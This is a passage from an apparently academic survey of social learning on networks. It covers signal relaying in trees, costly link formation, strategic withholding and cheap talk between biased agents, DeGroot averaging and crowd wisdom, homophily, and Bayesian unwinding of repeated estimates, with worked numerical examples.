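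If every agent waits until no more signals can reach it, an agent in layer j of a downward tree holds j signals, its own and one from each agent above it. In an upward tree with m layers, an agent in layer j holds its own signal and those of everyone below it, 2^(m−j+1) − 1 in total. The table shows some layers of a tree with ten layers and 1,023 agents.

| Layer | Agents | Signals each holds, downward flow | Signals each holds, upward flow |
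|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 1 | 1 | 1,023 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 63 |
| 9 | 256 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 (bottom) | 512 | 10 | 1 |
| Average over all agents | | 9.01 | 9.01 |

The averages are equal because reversing the flow only swaps who hears whom in each pair. But with ρ = τ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the average agent is right 47% of the time in the downward tree and 33% in the upward one. The upward tree does worse because it gives most of the additional signals to a few agents near the top, and an additional signal helps an agent less when it already has many.

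Fan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They give a learning rate of n^(−3/4) for the upward tree, much faster than their rate for the downward one, and infer that bottom-up communication is more efficient. The claim is in both the 2012 version and the manuscript they revised for the journal. It conflicts with their own necessary condition. Half the agents in an upward tree hold one signal at every n, so Aₙ can never exceed

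½ + ½ erf(ε√((ρ + τ)/2)).

Perfect learning is impossible if this is below 1 − η, which is the case for the small ε they have in mind and any reasonably small η. With the numbers above, Aₙ stays at about 33% no matter how tall the tree grows, and the probability of failure tends to one.

The error is in the last step of their derivation. Their formula for δₙ is a sum over the layers, divided by n. The bottom layer contributes about n/2 equal terms, so after the division its contribution stays constant as n grows. With ρ = τ = 1, ε = 0.2 and η = 0.1, this contribution alone is about 7.9, which is useless as a bound on a probability. An upward tree does work for an organisation where only the top agent makes a decision, because that agent can reach the pooled estimate.

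Perfect learning occurs in the downward tree if everyone keeps listening, because the agents with at most k signals are all in the top k layers, whose share of the population shrinks to zero as the tree grows. The rate is the one in the log₂ n row of the earlier table, so with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the tree needs at least 53 layers, or about nine quadrillion agents, before learning is possible.

Agents will not listen that long under the assumptions behind the cap on rounds. With γ = ½, as Fan and colleagues assume, an agent with x signals waits for one more only if

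ψ < 2/(ρ + τx) − 1/(ρ + τ(x + 1)).

The right-hand side falls towards zero as x grows. To keep the bottom layer listening, Fan and colleagues let ψ vary with n and require it to stay below this limit, so a positive ψ must shrink towards zero. With ρ = τ = 1 and 20 layers, or about a million agents, ψ must be below 0.0524. An agent who stops at once then has a payoff of about −0.45, so the assumption (ρ + τ)ψ > 1 fails. Agents in the top 18 layers, a quarter of the population, still have negative payoffs even after collecting every signal that can reach them. They keep listening partly because delay shrinks their losses.

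Fan and colleagues relax the assumption in their supplement, but only for a ψ that stays fixed as the population grows. For any fixed positive ψ, agents in the downward tree stop after a limited number of signals, and perfect learning fails. A fixed ψ of zero or less would keep everyone listening to the end, but all payoffs would be negative.

With ρ = τ = ψ = 1 and γ = ½, no agent listens to others in either tree. With γ = 0.9, agents in the downward tree stop with at most three signals and are correct about 31% of the time. In the upward tree, agents stop with at most seven signals, and the average agent is correct about 30% of the time. An agent with a million others below it bases its estimate on seven signals.

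## Choosing whom to hear and whether to tell the truth

So far, agents have taken the network as given and passed on accurate signals. But people also choose their contacts, who may have reasons to keep quiet or to mislead them.

### Paying for a link

Acemoglu and colleagues add a stage before the first round, in which each agent decides whom to hear from. Everyone belongs to a *social clique*, such as a circle of friends, whose members hear each other at no cost. An agent pays a fixed cost c to hear from anyone outside the clique. The link runs one way, so only the agent who pays receives signals through it.

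Suppose ρ = τ = ψ = 1, γ = 0.99 and c = 0.04, and the population includes one clique so large that its pooled estimate is practically exact. A member of a clique of k agents holds k signals after one round. If the member pays c for a link to somebody in the large clique, that person's own signal arrives in the first round and the rest of the large clique's signals in the second. The member therefore chooses between γ(ψ − 1/(ρ + τk)) without the link and almost γ²ψ − c with it. The last column gives the chance of coming within 0.2 of the state.

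| Clique size | Payoff without a link | Payoff with a link | Does a link pay? | Chance that a member ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.891 | 0.940 | yes | nearly 100% |
| 18 | 0.938 | 0.940 | yes | nearly 100% |
| 19 | 0.941 | 0.940 | no | 63% |
| 24 | 0.950 | 0.940 | no | 68% |
| 99 | 0.980 | 0.940 | no | 95% |

Members of the clique of 24 start with better information than members of the clique of nine but end with worse information. Free links to friends have the same effect here as a precise private signal, because a clique of k agents is like one agent whose signal has precision kτ.

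Only one member of the clique of nine pays. The others receive everything from that member a round later, which is worth 0.970 to each of them. In the clique of 24, a member who paid would lose 0.010, while the other 23 would each gain 0.020. The group would gain about 0.45 in total, but no member has a reason to pay.

Acemoglu and colleagues define a threshold as the smallest clique size at which the payoff without a link is at least as high as the payoff with one. Their formula leaves out the contact's own signal, which can justify a link by itself when the link cost c is low. With ψ = 2, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.02, the formula gives a threshold of 4, but a member of a clique of four earns 1.62 without a link and 1.63 by linking to one outsider and stopping after the first round. The argument that large cliques stay closed holds with a higher threshold, because once γ/(ρ + τk) is no larger than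 c, even perfect knowledge after one round would not justify the cost of a link.

### Which populations connect

If the number of cliques above the threshold grows in proportion to the population, perfect asymptotic learning fails in every equilibrium. The average size of these cliques is then limited, so a fixed share of agents belongs to groups that are too well informed to buy links and too small to be accurate. In a population made up of cliques of 24, each agent is right 68% of the time, regardless of population size.

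Learning occurs in every equilibrium if agents are patient enough, one clique grows without limit, and the number of cliques above the threshold becomes negligible relative to the population. For example, one clique could contain 1% of the agents while everyone else belongs to a clique of nine. The large clique is then the hub, and each small clique forms a link to it.

When all cliques stay small, no such hub exists, but the cliques can form a ring. One member of each clique pays to hear from somebody in the next, so every signal eventually reaches every clique. Suppose again that the cliques have nine members each and that ρ = τ = 1. A link to one isolated clique lowers the expected squared error from 1/10 to 1/19, or by 0.047, while a link into a long ring lowers it by almost 0.1.

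If c = 0.04 and agents hardly mind waiting, a link is worth forming even when the other clique is isolated, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that the ring forms in every equilibrium. If c = 0.06, the ring is still an equilibrium, but so is a population of isolated cliques. When the cliques are isolated, nobody forms a link because everyone expects each other clique to have only its own nine signals.

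The ring requires agents with almost unlimited patience. Acemoglu and colleagues let the discount rate go to zero at each population size before they let the population grow. With a fixed γ below 1, agents wait a limited number of rounds. They also buy a limited number of links, no more than 12 when c = 0.04, because even unlimited further information is worth at most 1/(ρ + τ) to an agent who already has one signal. Small cliques then give each agent a bounded number of signals, and perfect learning fails. For agents with a fixed degree of impatience, hubs can form only through free links.

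### Keeping a neighbour listening

Acemoglu and colleagues also consider agents who can send any message they like. Agents in their model don't care how accurate other people's estimates are, so they gain nothing directly from misleading a neighbour. But a neighbour who stops listening has no new signals to pass on, so an agent may want to mislead a neighbour into listening for longer.

In their example, agent A stops after one round if agent B reports its signal. If B hides it, A knows less, waits another round and collects three more agents' signals, which then reach B. They give no numbers, but the following version uses ρ = τ = ψ = 1 and γ = 0.89. A hears from B, C and D, and B hears from A and D. C hears from three others. D hears from E, who hears from twelve others.

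| | B reports its signal | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Signals A holds after one round | 4 | 3 |
| A's payoff from stopping then | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| A's payoff from waiting another round | 0.791 | 0.779 |
| Rounds A listens | 1 | 2 |
| Rounds B listens | 1 | 3 |
| Signals B ends with | 3 | 20 |
| B's payoff, measured from the start | 0.668 | 0.671 |

(A's payoffs are measured at the end of the first round.) In the third round, B can receive the signals of E's twelve contacts through D. Those twelve signals alone are not worth the wait, but they are when combined with the three that A has collected from C's contacts. B's expected squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.048, while A's payoff, measured from the start, falls from 0.712 to 0.693.

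The trick works only because B has a second source. One round after A's decision, B has all the information A would have had if B had been honest. If A would not wait for three more signals with that information, B would not either, unless other signals were due at the same time.

Reporting a false reading would not help B either. How long A waits depends on how many signals A has, not on their values, so a false reading would make A stop as early as a true one.

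### Why hubs can hear the truth

A sender gains nothing by hiding a signal if the receiver will stop anyway. Suppose that ρ = τ = ψ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that an agent hears from ten others. If one of them stays silent, the agent still holds ten signals after the first round, including its own, and earns 0.909 by stopping. Waiting another round would earn it at most 0.9, even with perfect knowledge. So no single sender can make this agent wait, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that honesty is a best choice for each sender if the others are honest.

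They conclude that if a network achieves perfect asymptotic learning with accurate messages, it also does so in some equilibrium when agents may send any message, true or false. Nearly everyone in such a network gets signals from hubs, so agents can rely on the hubs' messages and ignore all others. The hubs have already made their own estimates when they pass the signals on, so they gain nothing by altering the signals.

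This honesty depends on agents being indifferent between lying and telling the truth. An agent who sends a hub a false reading still knows its own true reading, so it loses nothing when the hub sends back what it has collected. Even a small incentive to mislead others could lead agents to lie.

Honesty is also never the only equilibrium. If everyone treats messages as noise, nobody has a reason to send meaningful ones, and if all messages are meaningless, nobody has a reason to listen. In this *babbling equilibrium*, which exists on every network, all agents act on their own signals alone. Fan and colleagues judge a network by its worst equilibrium, so under their definition a group whose members can send any message learns only if it would have learned without any links. Acemoglu and colleagues note that babbling also breaks their result that one very large clique guarantees learning, because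 nobody forms a costly link that carries only noise.

Withholding information can also make a population more accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues sketch a network in which two well-placed agents withhold what they know, so their many listeners wait a round longer and hear from more people. The same would happen in the earlier example of followers and relays at γ = 0.90 if the relays withheld their sources' signals. The followers would wait for the third round and learn from everyone, so perfect learning would occur. But the followers would be worse off, because they would rather have an estimate from 115 signals a round earlier.

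### Agents who want different outcomes

Agents have a stronger reason to mislead when they care about each other's decisions and disagree about what those decisions should be. For example, national leaders set their own environmental policies, but each country's policy affects the others. Economists call messages *cheap talk* when they cost nothing to send and nobody can check them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model of cheap talk in 1982, with one informed sender and one receiver who makes the decision.

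Galeotti, Ghiglino and Squintani (2013), in *Strategic information transmission networks*, extend this model to n agents who all have signals and make decisions. The state θ lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each agent's signal is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. Agent i wants every agent's action to be close to θ + bᵢ, where the *bias* bᵢ measures how far i's preferred action is from the state. After one round of messages, everybody acts.

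Suppose agent i has a higher bias than agent j and sends j a private message. Galeotti and colleagues' condition for honesty follows in four steps.

1. An agent who holds m signals, of which l are 1, expects the state to be (l + 1)/(m + 2). If kⱼ agents are honest with j, then j holds kⱼ + 1 signals.
2. By reporting a 1 instead of a 0, agent i therefore raises j's action by 1/(kⱼ + 3).
3. From i's point of view, j's action is too low by bᵢ − bⱼ on average. Raising it by some amount helps i if that amount is less than twice the gap, and overshoots by too much otherwise.
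4. Agent i is therefore honest with j exactly when |bᵢ − bⱼ| ≤ 1/(2(kⱼ + 3)).

The more honest messages j receives, the harder it is for j to get another. With a bias gap of 0.05, j can have at most seven honest informants, and with a gap of 0.01 at most 47. When only the timing of decisions mattered, a large audience made a hub safe from manipulation, because no single message could change how long it waited. Here, the same lack of influence makes lying safer, because one false message can't move the hub's action further than the liar wants. However large the population, a hub can collect only a limited number of honest private signals from agents whose aims differ from its own by more than a fixed amount.

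Galeotti and colleagues also find that every agent prefers honest messages to be spread evenly. In an example with five agents whose biases are equally spaced, the other four can all be honest with the middle agent, or the middle agent can be honest with three of them. The second arrangement has one fewer honest link, but its average expected squared error, excluding the part due to bias, is 0.047 instead of 0.049. The error is lower because three agents each get a second signal, which reduces error more than a fourth or fifth signal to one agent.

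Hagenbach and Koessler (2009), in *Strategic Communication Networks*, study agents who want to match their own ideal action, θ + bᵢ, and also each other's actions. In their model, the state is the sum of everybody's independent signals. A message therefore moves the receiver by an amount that does not depend on how many others are honest with the receiver, and the crowding effect disappears. Another effect replaces it. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the weight on matching others, and let v be the difference between the two values that agent i's signal can take. Agent i can be honest with a set of r receivers if and only if every subset of r′ of them satisfies

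|bᵢ − average bias of the subset| ≤ v (n − 1 + α)(n − 1 − αr′) / (2(n − 1)(n − 1 − αr)).

The condition has to hold for every subset of receivers because the sender could lie to some and not to others. It is easier to satisfy for a given subset when the whole set of receivers is larger, because a lie to a few leaves them poorly coordinated with everyone who heard the truth.

Hagenbach and Koessler give an example with four agents, α = 1/2, v = 36/7 and biases of −4.1, 0, 3.8 and 4.1. The second agent can't be honest with only one other agent, because their biases would have to differ by at most 3. If it talks to all three, its bias can differ by up to 5 from each receiver's bias, 4 from the average of each pair and 3 from the average of all three. These conditions all hold, so it can be honest with all three at once, though not with any smaller group.

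In this model, an honest exchange leaves the agents outside it worse off, because those who took part now act on information that the others lack, which makes their actions harder to match. Total payoffs still rise with every honest link.

### Large and small groups

Both papers also consider a population divided into two groups, where members of the same group share a bias and the two groups' biases differ. In both, members of the larger group are more honest with the smaller group than the smaller group's members are with them, but for different reasons.

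In Galeotti and colleagues' model, the cause is crowding. Suppose the groups have 30 and 10 members, the bias gap is 0.02, and all messages are private. Members of one group will then be honest with an agent in the other only if that agent has at most 22 honest informants in total. A member of the small group already hears from nine of its own, which leaves room for 13 honest messages from the large group. A member of the large group already hears from 29, so nobody in the small group is honest with it. With these group sizes, everyone can be honest with everyone if the gap is below 1/84, and no honest message crosses between the groups if the gap is above 1/26.

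In Hagenbach and Koessler's model, members of a large group have reason to tell outsiders the truth because players want to act alike, and a lie would put the outsiders out of step with many of the group's members.

Public messages can help in Galeotti and colleagues' model because a lie to the other group also misleads the sender's own. With two groups of 20, everyone can be honest with everyone else in private only if the gap between the groups' preferences is at most 1/84, or about 0.012. If every message goes to everybody, full honesty is possible up to a gap of about 0.023. When the gap is large enough, nobody is honest in public, and private messages do better because members of each group are still honest with one another.

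### Relays with their own agendas

In these two models, agents send one round of messages about their own signals, so nobody relays anything. Foerster, in *Dynamics of strategic information transmission in social networks*, lets agents with different preferences exchange cheap talk with their neighbours repeatedly. Essentially the only equilibria in which everyone becomes fully informed are those where all communication is truthful along a tree, a part of the network without loops.

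Evidence can also be lost in relaying when it is checkable. Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that full disclosure is an equilibrium when an expert who can stay silent but cannot lie talks directly to the decision maker. The decision maker treats silence as a sign that the evidence goes against the expert's wishes, so the expert gains nothing by it. Squintani's *Strategic Disclosure in Networks* (2025) adds intermediaries who can also withhold the evidence, and proves that all the evidence reaches the decision maker if and only if the expert and all the intermediaries are biased in the same direction relative to the decision maker.

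Suppose the state is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the decision maker wants the action to equal the state. The expert wants the action 0.1 higher than that, and the only intermediary wants it 0.1 lower. In one equilibrium, the decision maker chooses 0.5 after hearing nothing. If the state is between 0.3 and 0.5, the expert prefers an action of 0.5 to one that matches the state, and so keeps quiet. If it is between 0.5 and 0.7, the intermediary prefers 0.5 and blocks the expert's report. Every state between 0.3 and 0.7 therefore stays hidden. The decision maker cannot deter both by assuming the worst after silence, because a low action would deter only the expert and a high action only the intermediary.

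This changes which network is best. When interests agree and information fades with distance, the best networks are stars. In Squintani's model, where links are costly and any agent may turn out to be the expert or the decision maker, the best network is a line in which agents stand in order of their preferences. Everyone between an expert and a decision maker is then on the expert's side of the decision maker, so nobody blocks the report. In a star with a moderate agent at the centre, a report from an extreme agent to a less extreme one on the same side has to pass through the centre, who is biased the other way relative to the receiver. Squintani's main model has no delay, and his result holds with fading information only if the fading is small compared with the differences in preferences. For impatient agents, a long line would have the same problems as the ring.

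### Honest clubs

Agents can have a reason to distort messages even if nobody is biased. In *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (Pin, 2026), agents want to be accurate and also to act like the people they are linked to. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row with links between neighbours, all precisions are 1, the prior mean is 0, and accuracy and agreement have equal weight. If everyone is honest, agent 2 hears from both sides and gives agent 1's signal a weight of 1/5, while agent 1 gives it 3/10. Agent 1 can pull agent 2's action closer to its own by exaggerating, and its best report is 5/4 of the true signal. With a signal of 2, exaggeration lowers agent 1's expected loss only from 0.3925 to 0.3875, but that is enough to rule out an equilibrium in which everyone tells the exact truth.

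The problem disappears in a clique with no outside links. All its members hold the same signals and choose the same action, so a lie can only make their actions differ. Pin then lets agents whose signals differ in quality choose their links, at a cost that rises with the number of links. He calls an arrangement stable if no group of agents could abandon it together so that at least one of them gains and none loses. The only stable arrangements are those in which the agents with the best signals form one closed clique, the next best form another, and so on down the ranking.

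Members of these clubs tell the truth, but the clubs can spread information badly. Suppose two agents have signals of precision 4 and two have signals of precision 1, with a prior precision of 1 and a cost of 0.05 per link for each agent. The two good observers pair up and have an expected squared error of 0.111 each, while the two poor observers pair up and have 0.333 each. If each good observer joined a poor one instead, all four would have an error of 0.167, and the total would fall from 0.889 to 0.667 with the same number of links. The mixed pairs would not last, because each good observer would do better by leaving to join the other.

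## When people pass on estimates instead of signals

Even honest estimates can mislead, because an estimate doesn't show which readings went into it. Suppose the four surveyors now have two-way links in a loop, from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1. They have no chart (ρ = 0), so the pooled estimate is the plain average of their readings of 21.2, 20.4, 19.9 and 20.9 metres, which is 20.6 metres.

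In the first round everyone reports a reading, and surveyor 3 averages her own with those of surveyors 2 and 4 to get 20.4 metres. In the second round, surveyor 2 reports 20.5 metres and surveyor 4 reports 20.67. If surveyor 3 treats both reports as new evidence, each worth three readings, she thinks she has nine readings, but she has counted her own three times and each of the others twice. Her new estimate of 20.52 metres is about as accurate as an average of 3.9 independent readings.

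The number of readings she thinks she has triples every round. After five rounds, each surveyor believes they have 243 readings and expects a typical miss of 6 centimetres, when the true figure is 50. The estimates still settle at 20.6 metres because the symmetrical loop repeats every reading equally often. On less symmetrical networks, repetition distorts the estimates as well.

### Repeated averaging

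The statistician Morris DeGroot gave the standard model of this behaviour in 1974. In each round, every agent replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates they hear, usually including their own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i puts on agent j. Each agent's weights are nonnegative, add up to 1 and never change. With normal signals and no prior, the first round of averaging matches Bayes' rule if the weights are proportional to the signals' precisions. From the second round on, agents make a mistake by keeping the same weights even though the estimates now share some of the same signals. Whether people behave this way has to be tested in experiments.

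Golub and Jackson (2010) show in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that all estimates converge on one value if every agent can reach every other along directed links and the lengths of the network's cycles have no common divisor above 1. The second condition rules out cases such as two agents who each adopt the other's estimate and so swap estimates forever. This condition holds if at least one agent puts some weight on their own estimate.

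The common value is a weighted average of the original signals, Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is agent i's *influence*. One round of averaging can't change where the process ends up, so the influences must satisfy

wᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼTⱼᵢ.

An agent is influential if influential agents pay attention to them. When links run both ways and everyone weights all their neighbours equally, each agent's influence is their number of links divided by the sum of everyone's numbers of links.

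The variance of Σ wᵢsᵢ is Σ wᵢ²/τ, the same as for an average of 1/Σ wᵢ² independent signals. The quantity 1/Σ wᵢ² is the group's *effective number of signals*. It equals n if everyone has the same influence and 1 if one agent has all the influence.

### Stars and rings

In this example, each agent in the four earlier networks of 100 also has a link to themselves, and everyone averages with equal weights. On the star, the hub has 100 links and each outer agent has two, so the total is 298. The hub's influence is 100/298, or about a third, and the effective number of signals is about 8.5. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.2, the group is right 44% of the time, compared with 95% for the pooled estimate. Adding agents hardly helps, since the effective number of signals, (3n − 2)²/(n² + 4n − 4), stays below 9 for every n.

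| Network | Largest influence | Effective number of signals | Rounds for the slowest error to shrink by a factor e | Rounds for full relaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1% | 100 | 760 | 50 |
| Grid | 1% | 100 | 13 | 10 |
| Star | 34% | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Complete | 1% | 100 | none left after 1 round | 1 |

The fourth column comes from the eigenvalues of T. Any pattern of disagreement is a sum of components that keep their shape under averaging, and each round shrinks each component by a constant factor, its eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue, 1, corresponds to the consensus. The second largest in absolute value, λ₂, corresponds to the disagreement that shrinks most slowly, which takes −1/ln|λ₂| rounds to shrink by a factor of e (about 2.7).

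On a ring, λ₂ = (1 + 2cos(2π/n))/3, or 0.9987 for 100 agents. The slowest-decaying part of the error is a single wave around the ring, with estimates too high on one side and too low on the other. Neighbours have nearly the same error, so each round of averaging removes little of it. After 50 rounds, when full relaying would have finished, an agent's estimate is only as precise as the average of about 20 signals, and after 760 rounds about 79. Doubling the length of the ring doubles the time for full relaying but quadruples the time for averaging.

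A star converges quickly but on a poor estimate, while a ring converges slowly on the best one. Golub and Jackson use further examples to show that speed and accuracy are independent. If everybody puts nearly all their weight on themselves and the rest on one particular agent, the group converges slowly to that agent's signal alone.

### When large crowds are wise

Golub and Jackson call a growing population *wise* if the largest error among its members' long-run estimates tends to zero in probability. If signals are independent, right on average, and have precision below some fixed limit, the population is wise if and only if w₁, the influence of its most influential member, tends to zero. This is because Σ wᵢ² lies between w₁² and w₁, so the variance of the consensus tends to zero exactly when w₁ does. It also follows that the effective number of signals lies between 1/w₁ and 1/w₁², which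 explains the ceiling of 9 on the star.

With equal weights and two-way links, a population is wise unless some agent keeps a fixed share of all links as the population grows. With other weights, influence can be much harder to spot. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, followers listen only to themselves and a leader. If each follower gives the leader just 1% of their attention, and the leader gives the followers 1% in total, the leader has half of all the influence. The leader's influence depends on how much attention the leader receives relative to how much the leader gives.

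In another example, agents stand in a row, and each puts 90% of their weight on the person in front and 10% on the person behind. The agents at the two ends put the missing neighbor's weight on themselves. Only the second agent hears the first directly. Yet in a long row, even one with a billion agents, the first agent has 89% of the influence and the effective number of signals is 1.25.

Golub and Jackson prove that two conditions together are enough for wisdom. No small group may receive attention out of all proportion to what it gives, and every sufficiently large but finite group must give at least some minimum of attention to the population at large. The row and the ring both break the second condition, but the ring is still wise, so the conditions are not necessary.

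Wisdom is another property defined in the limit of a large population, and the standard for finite groups is much stricter. DeMarzo and colleagues found that averaging gives a fixed population the pooled estimate only if each agent's influence is, in effect, proportional to the precision of their signal. The equal-weight star meets this condition if the hub's signal is 50 times as precise as each other agent's.

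Whether discussion helps a finite group also depends on what we compare the consensus with. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) derives conditions under which averaging improves, optimises or undermines a group's collective estimate. On the star, discussion undermines the group's collective accuracy, because an outsider could get the pooled estimate by averaging the 100 original signals. Each member still ends up with a more accurate estimate, based on the equivalent of 8.5 signals instead of one.

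### Why hubs harm averaging

When signals are tagged, a hub helps impatient agents because it passes each signal on unchanged and the recipients weight them all equally. When agents average estimates instead, the hub's estimate gets worse in the second round. After one round on the star, the hub holds the average of all 100 signals, while each outer agent holds the average of their own signal and the hub's. When the hub averages these estimates, its original signal comes back to it through 99 people and makes up half of its new estimate, which is only as accurate as the average of four signals.

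A little memory would prevent this. If the hub stopped listening after the first round and kept repeating the pooled estimate, each outer agent would halve its distance to that estimate every round, so the whole group would converge to it.

Adding links among the outer agents reduces the hub's influence. If the 99 outer agents form a ring, the hub's influence falls to 20% and the group's estimate is as accurate as the average of 21 signals. If each outer agent instead has eight links to other outer agents, the estimate is as accurate as the average of 60 signals.

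Some networks support learning through one kind of exchange but not the other. Under preferential attachment, the largest number of links any agent has grows only like √n, so the best-connected agent's influence tends to zero and an averaging population is wise. Impatient agents who pass on tagged signals fail to learn on the same network. The comparison slightly favors averaging, since Golub and Jackson let people keep averaging for as long as it takes.

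Agents could also put less weight on popular neighbours. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) finds that such weights can turn an unwise population into a wise one, that weights in favour of popular neighbours do the reverse, and that accuracy may come at the cost of speed. All of this is visible on the star with 100 agents, although weights in favour of the hub are also slower there than equal weights:

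| Weight on each estimate | Hub's influence | Effective number of signals | Rounds to shrink the slowest error by a factor e |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its owner's number of links | 60% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Equal | 34% | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| In inverse proportion to that number | 1.9% | 99 | 50 |

Averaging also lets one person who never updates mislead everyone else. Suppose a surveyor on the ring never changes an estimate that is a metre too high, while everyone else starts with the true depth. Averaging eventually pulls all 99 others up to the wrong figure. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) proposes a more robust rule, in which agents move only as far as needed to come within a margin ε of their neighbours' average. With a margin of 1 centimetre, only the seven nearest surveyors on each side of the stubborn one would move.

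### Divided groups

Shortest paths are a poor guide to how fast averaging works. If one link joins two cliques of 50, all tagged signals arrive within three rounds. Under averaging, the difference between the cliques' estimates takes about 1,300 rounds to shrink by a factor of e, because only one of the 50 members in each clique hears from the other clique.

Golub and Jackson (2012), in *How Homophily Affects the Speed of Learning and Best-Response Dynamics*, study milder divisions of this kind. *Homophily* is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. In the simplest version of the model, the population consists of m groups of equal size. Two members of the same group have a link with probability pₛ, and two members of different groups with a smaller probability p_d. Homophily is then

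h = (pₛ − p_d)/(m p̄),

where p̄ is the average probability of a link. It is 0 if people ignore group membership and 1 if they link only within their group.

Homophily defined this way equals the second-largest eigenvalue of a small table that records what fraction of its links each group has with each other group. In large populations it also determines the second eigenvalue of the full network, so one can predict the speed without knowing who has links to whom. Starting from the least favourable opinions, the number of rounds until estimates are within a small multiple of 1/n of consensus is about

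ln n / ln(1/h),

and the true number is at most about twice or half of this. With 10,000 people in two equal groups, the formula gives these values:

| Share of links within one's own group | Homophily h | Rounds to consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 6 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 41 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 456 |

The number of links per person doesn't appear in the formula. As long as the network isn't too sparse to begin with, doubling everyone's contacts in both groups doesn't speed up consensus, because people still give each group the same share of their attention. Golub and Jackson note that a single piece of news, by contrast, travels along shortest paths, so more links speed it up and homophily makes no difference.

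Homophily can make a group's vote less accurate after some discussion than after none. In one of Golub and Jackson's applications, people vote on a question with one right answer, and most of the evidence for it is in a minority group. Suppose 26 of 60 people in the majority and 30 of 40 in the minority have signals that favour the right answer. A vote before any discussion favours the right answer by 56 to 44. Once discussion starts, each group quickly agrees internally, and all 60 members of the majority favour the wrong answer. The population eventually reaches the right answer because the overall average is 0.56, but with h = 0.98 the majority needs about 37 more rounds to switch.

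### When most people start without an opinion

In the model of diffusion and averaging by Banerjee and colleagues, only a few agents, the seeds, have a signal, whereas so far everyone has had one. A seed has more influence if its opinion is the first to reach many others. The published version, *Naïve Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2021), shows that this influence is approximately the share of all links held by the agents who are closer to that seed than to any other. A seed with few links but many uninformed agents around it therefore has more influence than a seed with many links that is surrounded by other seeds.

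Wisdom can therefore fail without any hub. Banerjee and colleagues construct a network in which evenly spaced spokes connect a branching tree to an enormous ring around it. Nobody has more than three links, so the population would be wise if everyone had a signal. But if only a few random members, the seeds, have signals, the opinion of the seed closest to a spoke reaches the tree first. It then spreads through the tree to all the other spokes, and from there over nearly the whole ring. In the limit of large networks, that seed has all the influence.

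Again, only very large networks come close to the limit. With two seeds on the ring, the probability that the first opinion reaches all the other spokes before the second reaches any is about 6% in a network of 180,000 agents, 73% in one of 43 million and 95% in one of ten billion.

The published simulations on the 75 village networks used 2 to 30 random seeds and lost an average of 22.4% of the signals, close to the figure in the earlier draft. Villages lost more when some seeds had much larger areas than others. Neither the spread in households' numbers of links nor the second eigenvalue was clearly related to the loss.

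More information is lost when seeds are close together. When 20 seeds came from only three parts of a village, their signals carried about as much information as 13 signals, a loss of 34.4%. Seeds in the middle of a cluster have no uninformed neighbours to persuade, so only the seeds at the edges influence the group. In an example with eight seeds in two clusters on a ring of 300, the signals averaged 0.375 but the group converged on 0.97. This matters in practice because the people whom companies and agricultural advisers inform first often know each other.

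### Undoing the averaging

Agents can do much better if they know how their neighbours formed their estimates. In the loop of four, surveyor 3 knows that surveyor 2's second report is the average of readings 1, 2 and 3. She already has readings 2 and 3, so reading 1 must be 3 × 20.5 − 20.4 − 19.9 = 21.2 metres. She gets the same figure from surveyor 4's report and recognises it as the same reading. After two rounds she has the pooled estimate and knows that it combines four readings, not nine.

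Mossel and colleagues show that this works on any connected network with two-way links when the signals are normal and equally precise and there is no prior information. Each agent does the following.

1. Keep every estimate heard so far. Each one is a weighted average of the original signals, with weights that depend only on the network and the round.
2. From those weights, work out the variance of each estimate and how far any two of them overlap. These numbers form a covariance matrix C.
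3. Combine the estimates with weights proportional to the row sums of C⁻¹, the inverse of C. This gives the most precise average available, and it can put negative weight on an estimate to cancel a repetition.
4. Work out what every other agent's new weights will be, and repeat.

The weights don't depend on the readings, so an agent could calculate all of them before anyone takes a reading. This requires inverting one matrix, no larger than n by n, per agent per round, which a computer can do easily for a group of 100.

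The proof that everyone reaches the pooled estimate within 2nD rounds, where D is the network's diameter, has three parts. First, an agent's estimate changes only when they hear something that isn't a combination of what they already know. This can happen at most n times, because there are only n signals.

Second, if an agent's estimate x stays the same for 2D rounds, everyone has the same estimate. The agent has heard a neighbour's estimate and still prefers x, so the neighbour's estimate is no better. The neighbour has heard x, so its estimate is no worse. Because the best combination is unique, the two estimates are equal. The same argument applies to the neighbour's neighbours, and so on through the whole network. Until the process ends, then, each agent's estimate must change at least once every 2D rounds, which gives the bound of 2nD.

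Agents always give their own signal a weight of at least 1/n, because nothing they hear can be more precise than an average of the other n − 1 signals. If all n agents agree on one estimate, that estimate gives each signal a weight of at least 1/n. The weights add up to 1, so each must be exactly 1/n.

The bound for a ring of 100 agents is 10,000 rounds, far more than it needs. Mossel and colleagues prove that D rounds are enough on trees, such as the star, and on networks where all pairs of agents at the same distance are in equivalent positions, such as the ring. The star therefore needs two rounds and the ring 50, the same as with tagged signals. An outer agent on the star only has to copy the hub's estimate, so it gets the best possible estimate without learning any other outer agent's reading. Mossel and colleagues show that estimates often preserve privacy in this way.

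The method requires everybody to know the network and the precisions, remember every report, and be sure that the others do the same and calculate correctly. If surveyor 3 wrongly believes that surveyors 2 and 4 hear from two different people, she will treat the two copies of reading 1 as separate readings and arrive at 20.72 metres.

### When the calculation is too hard

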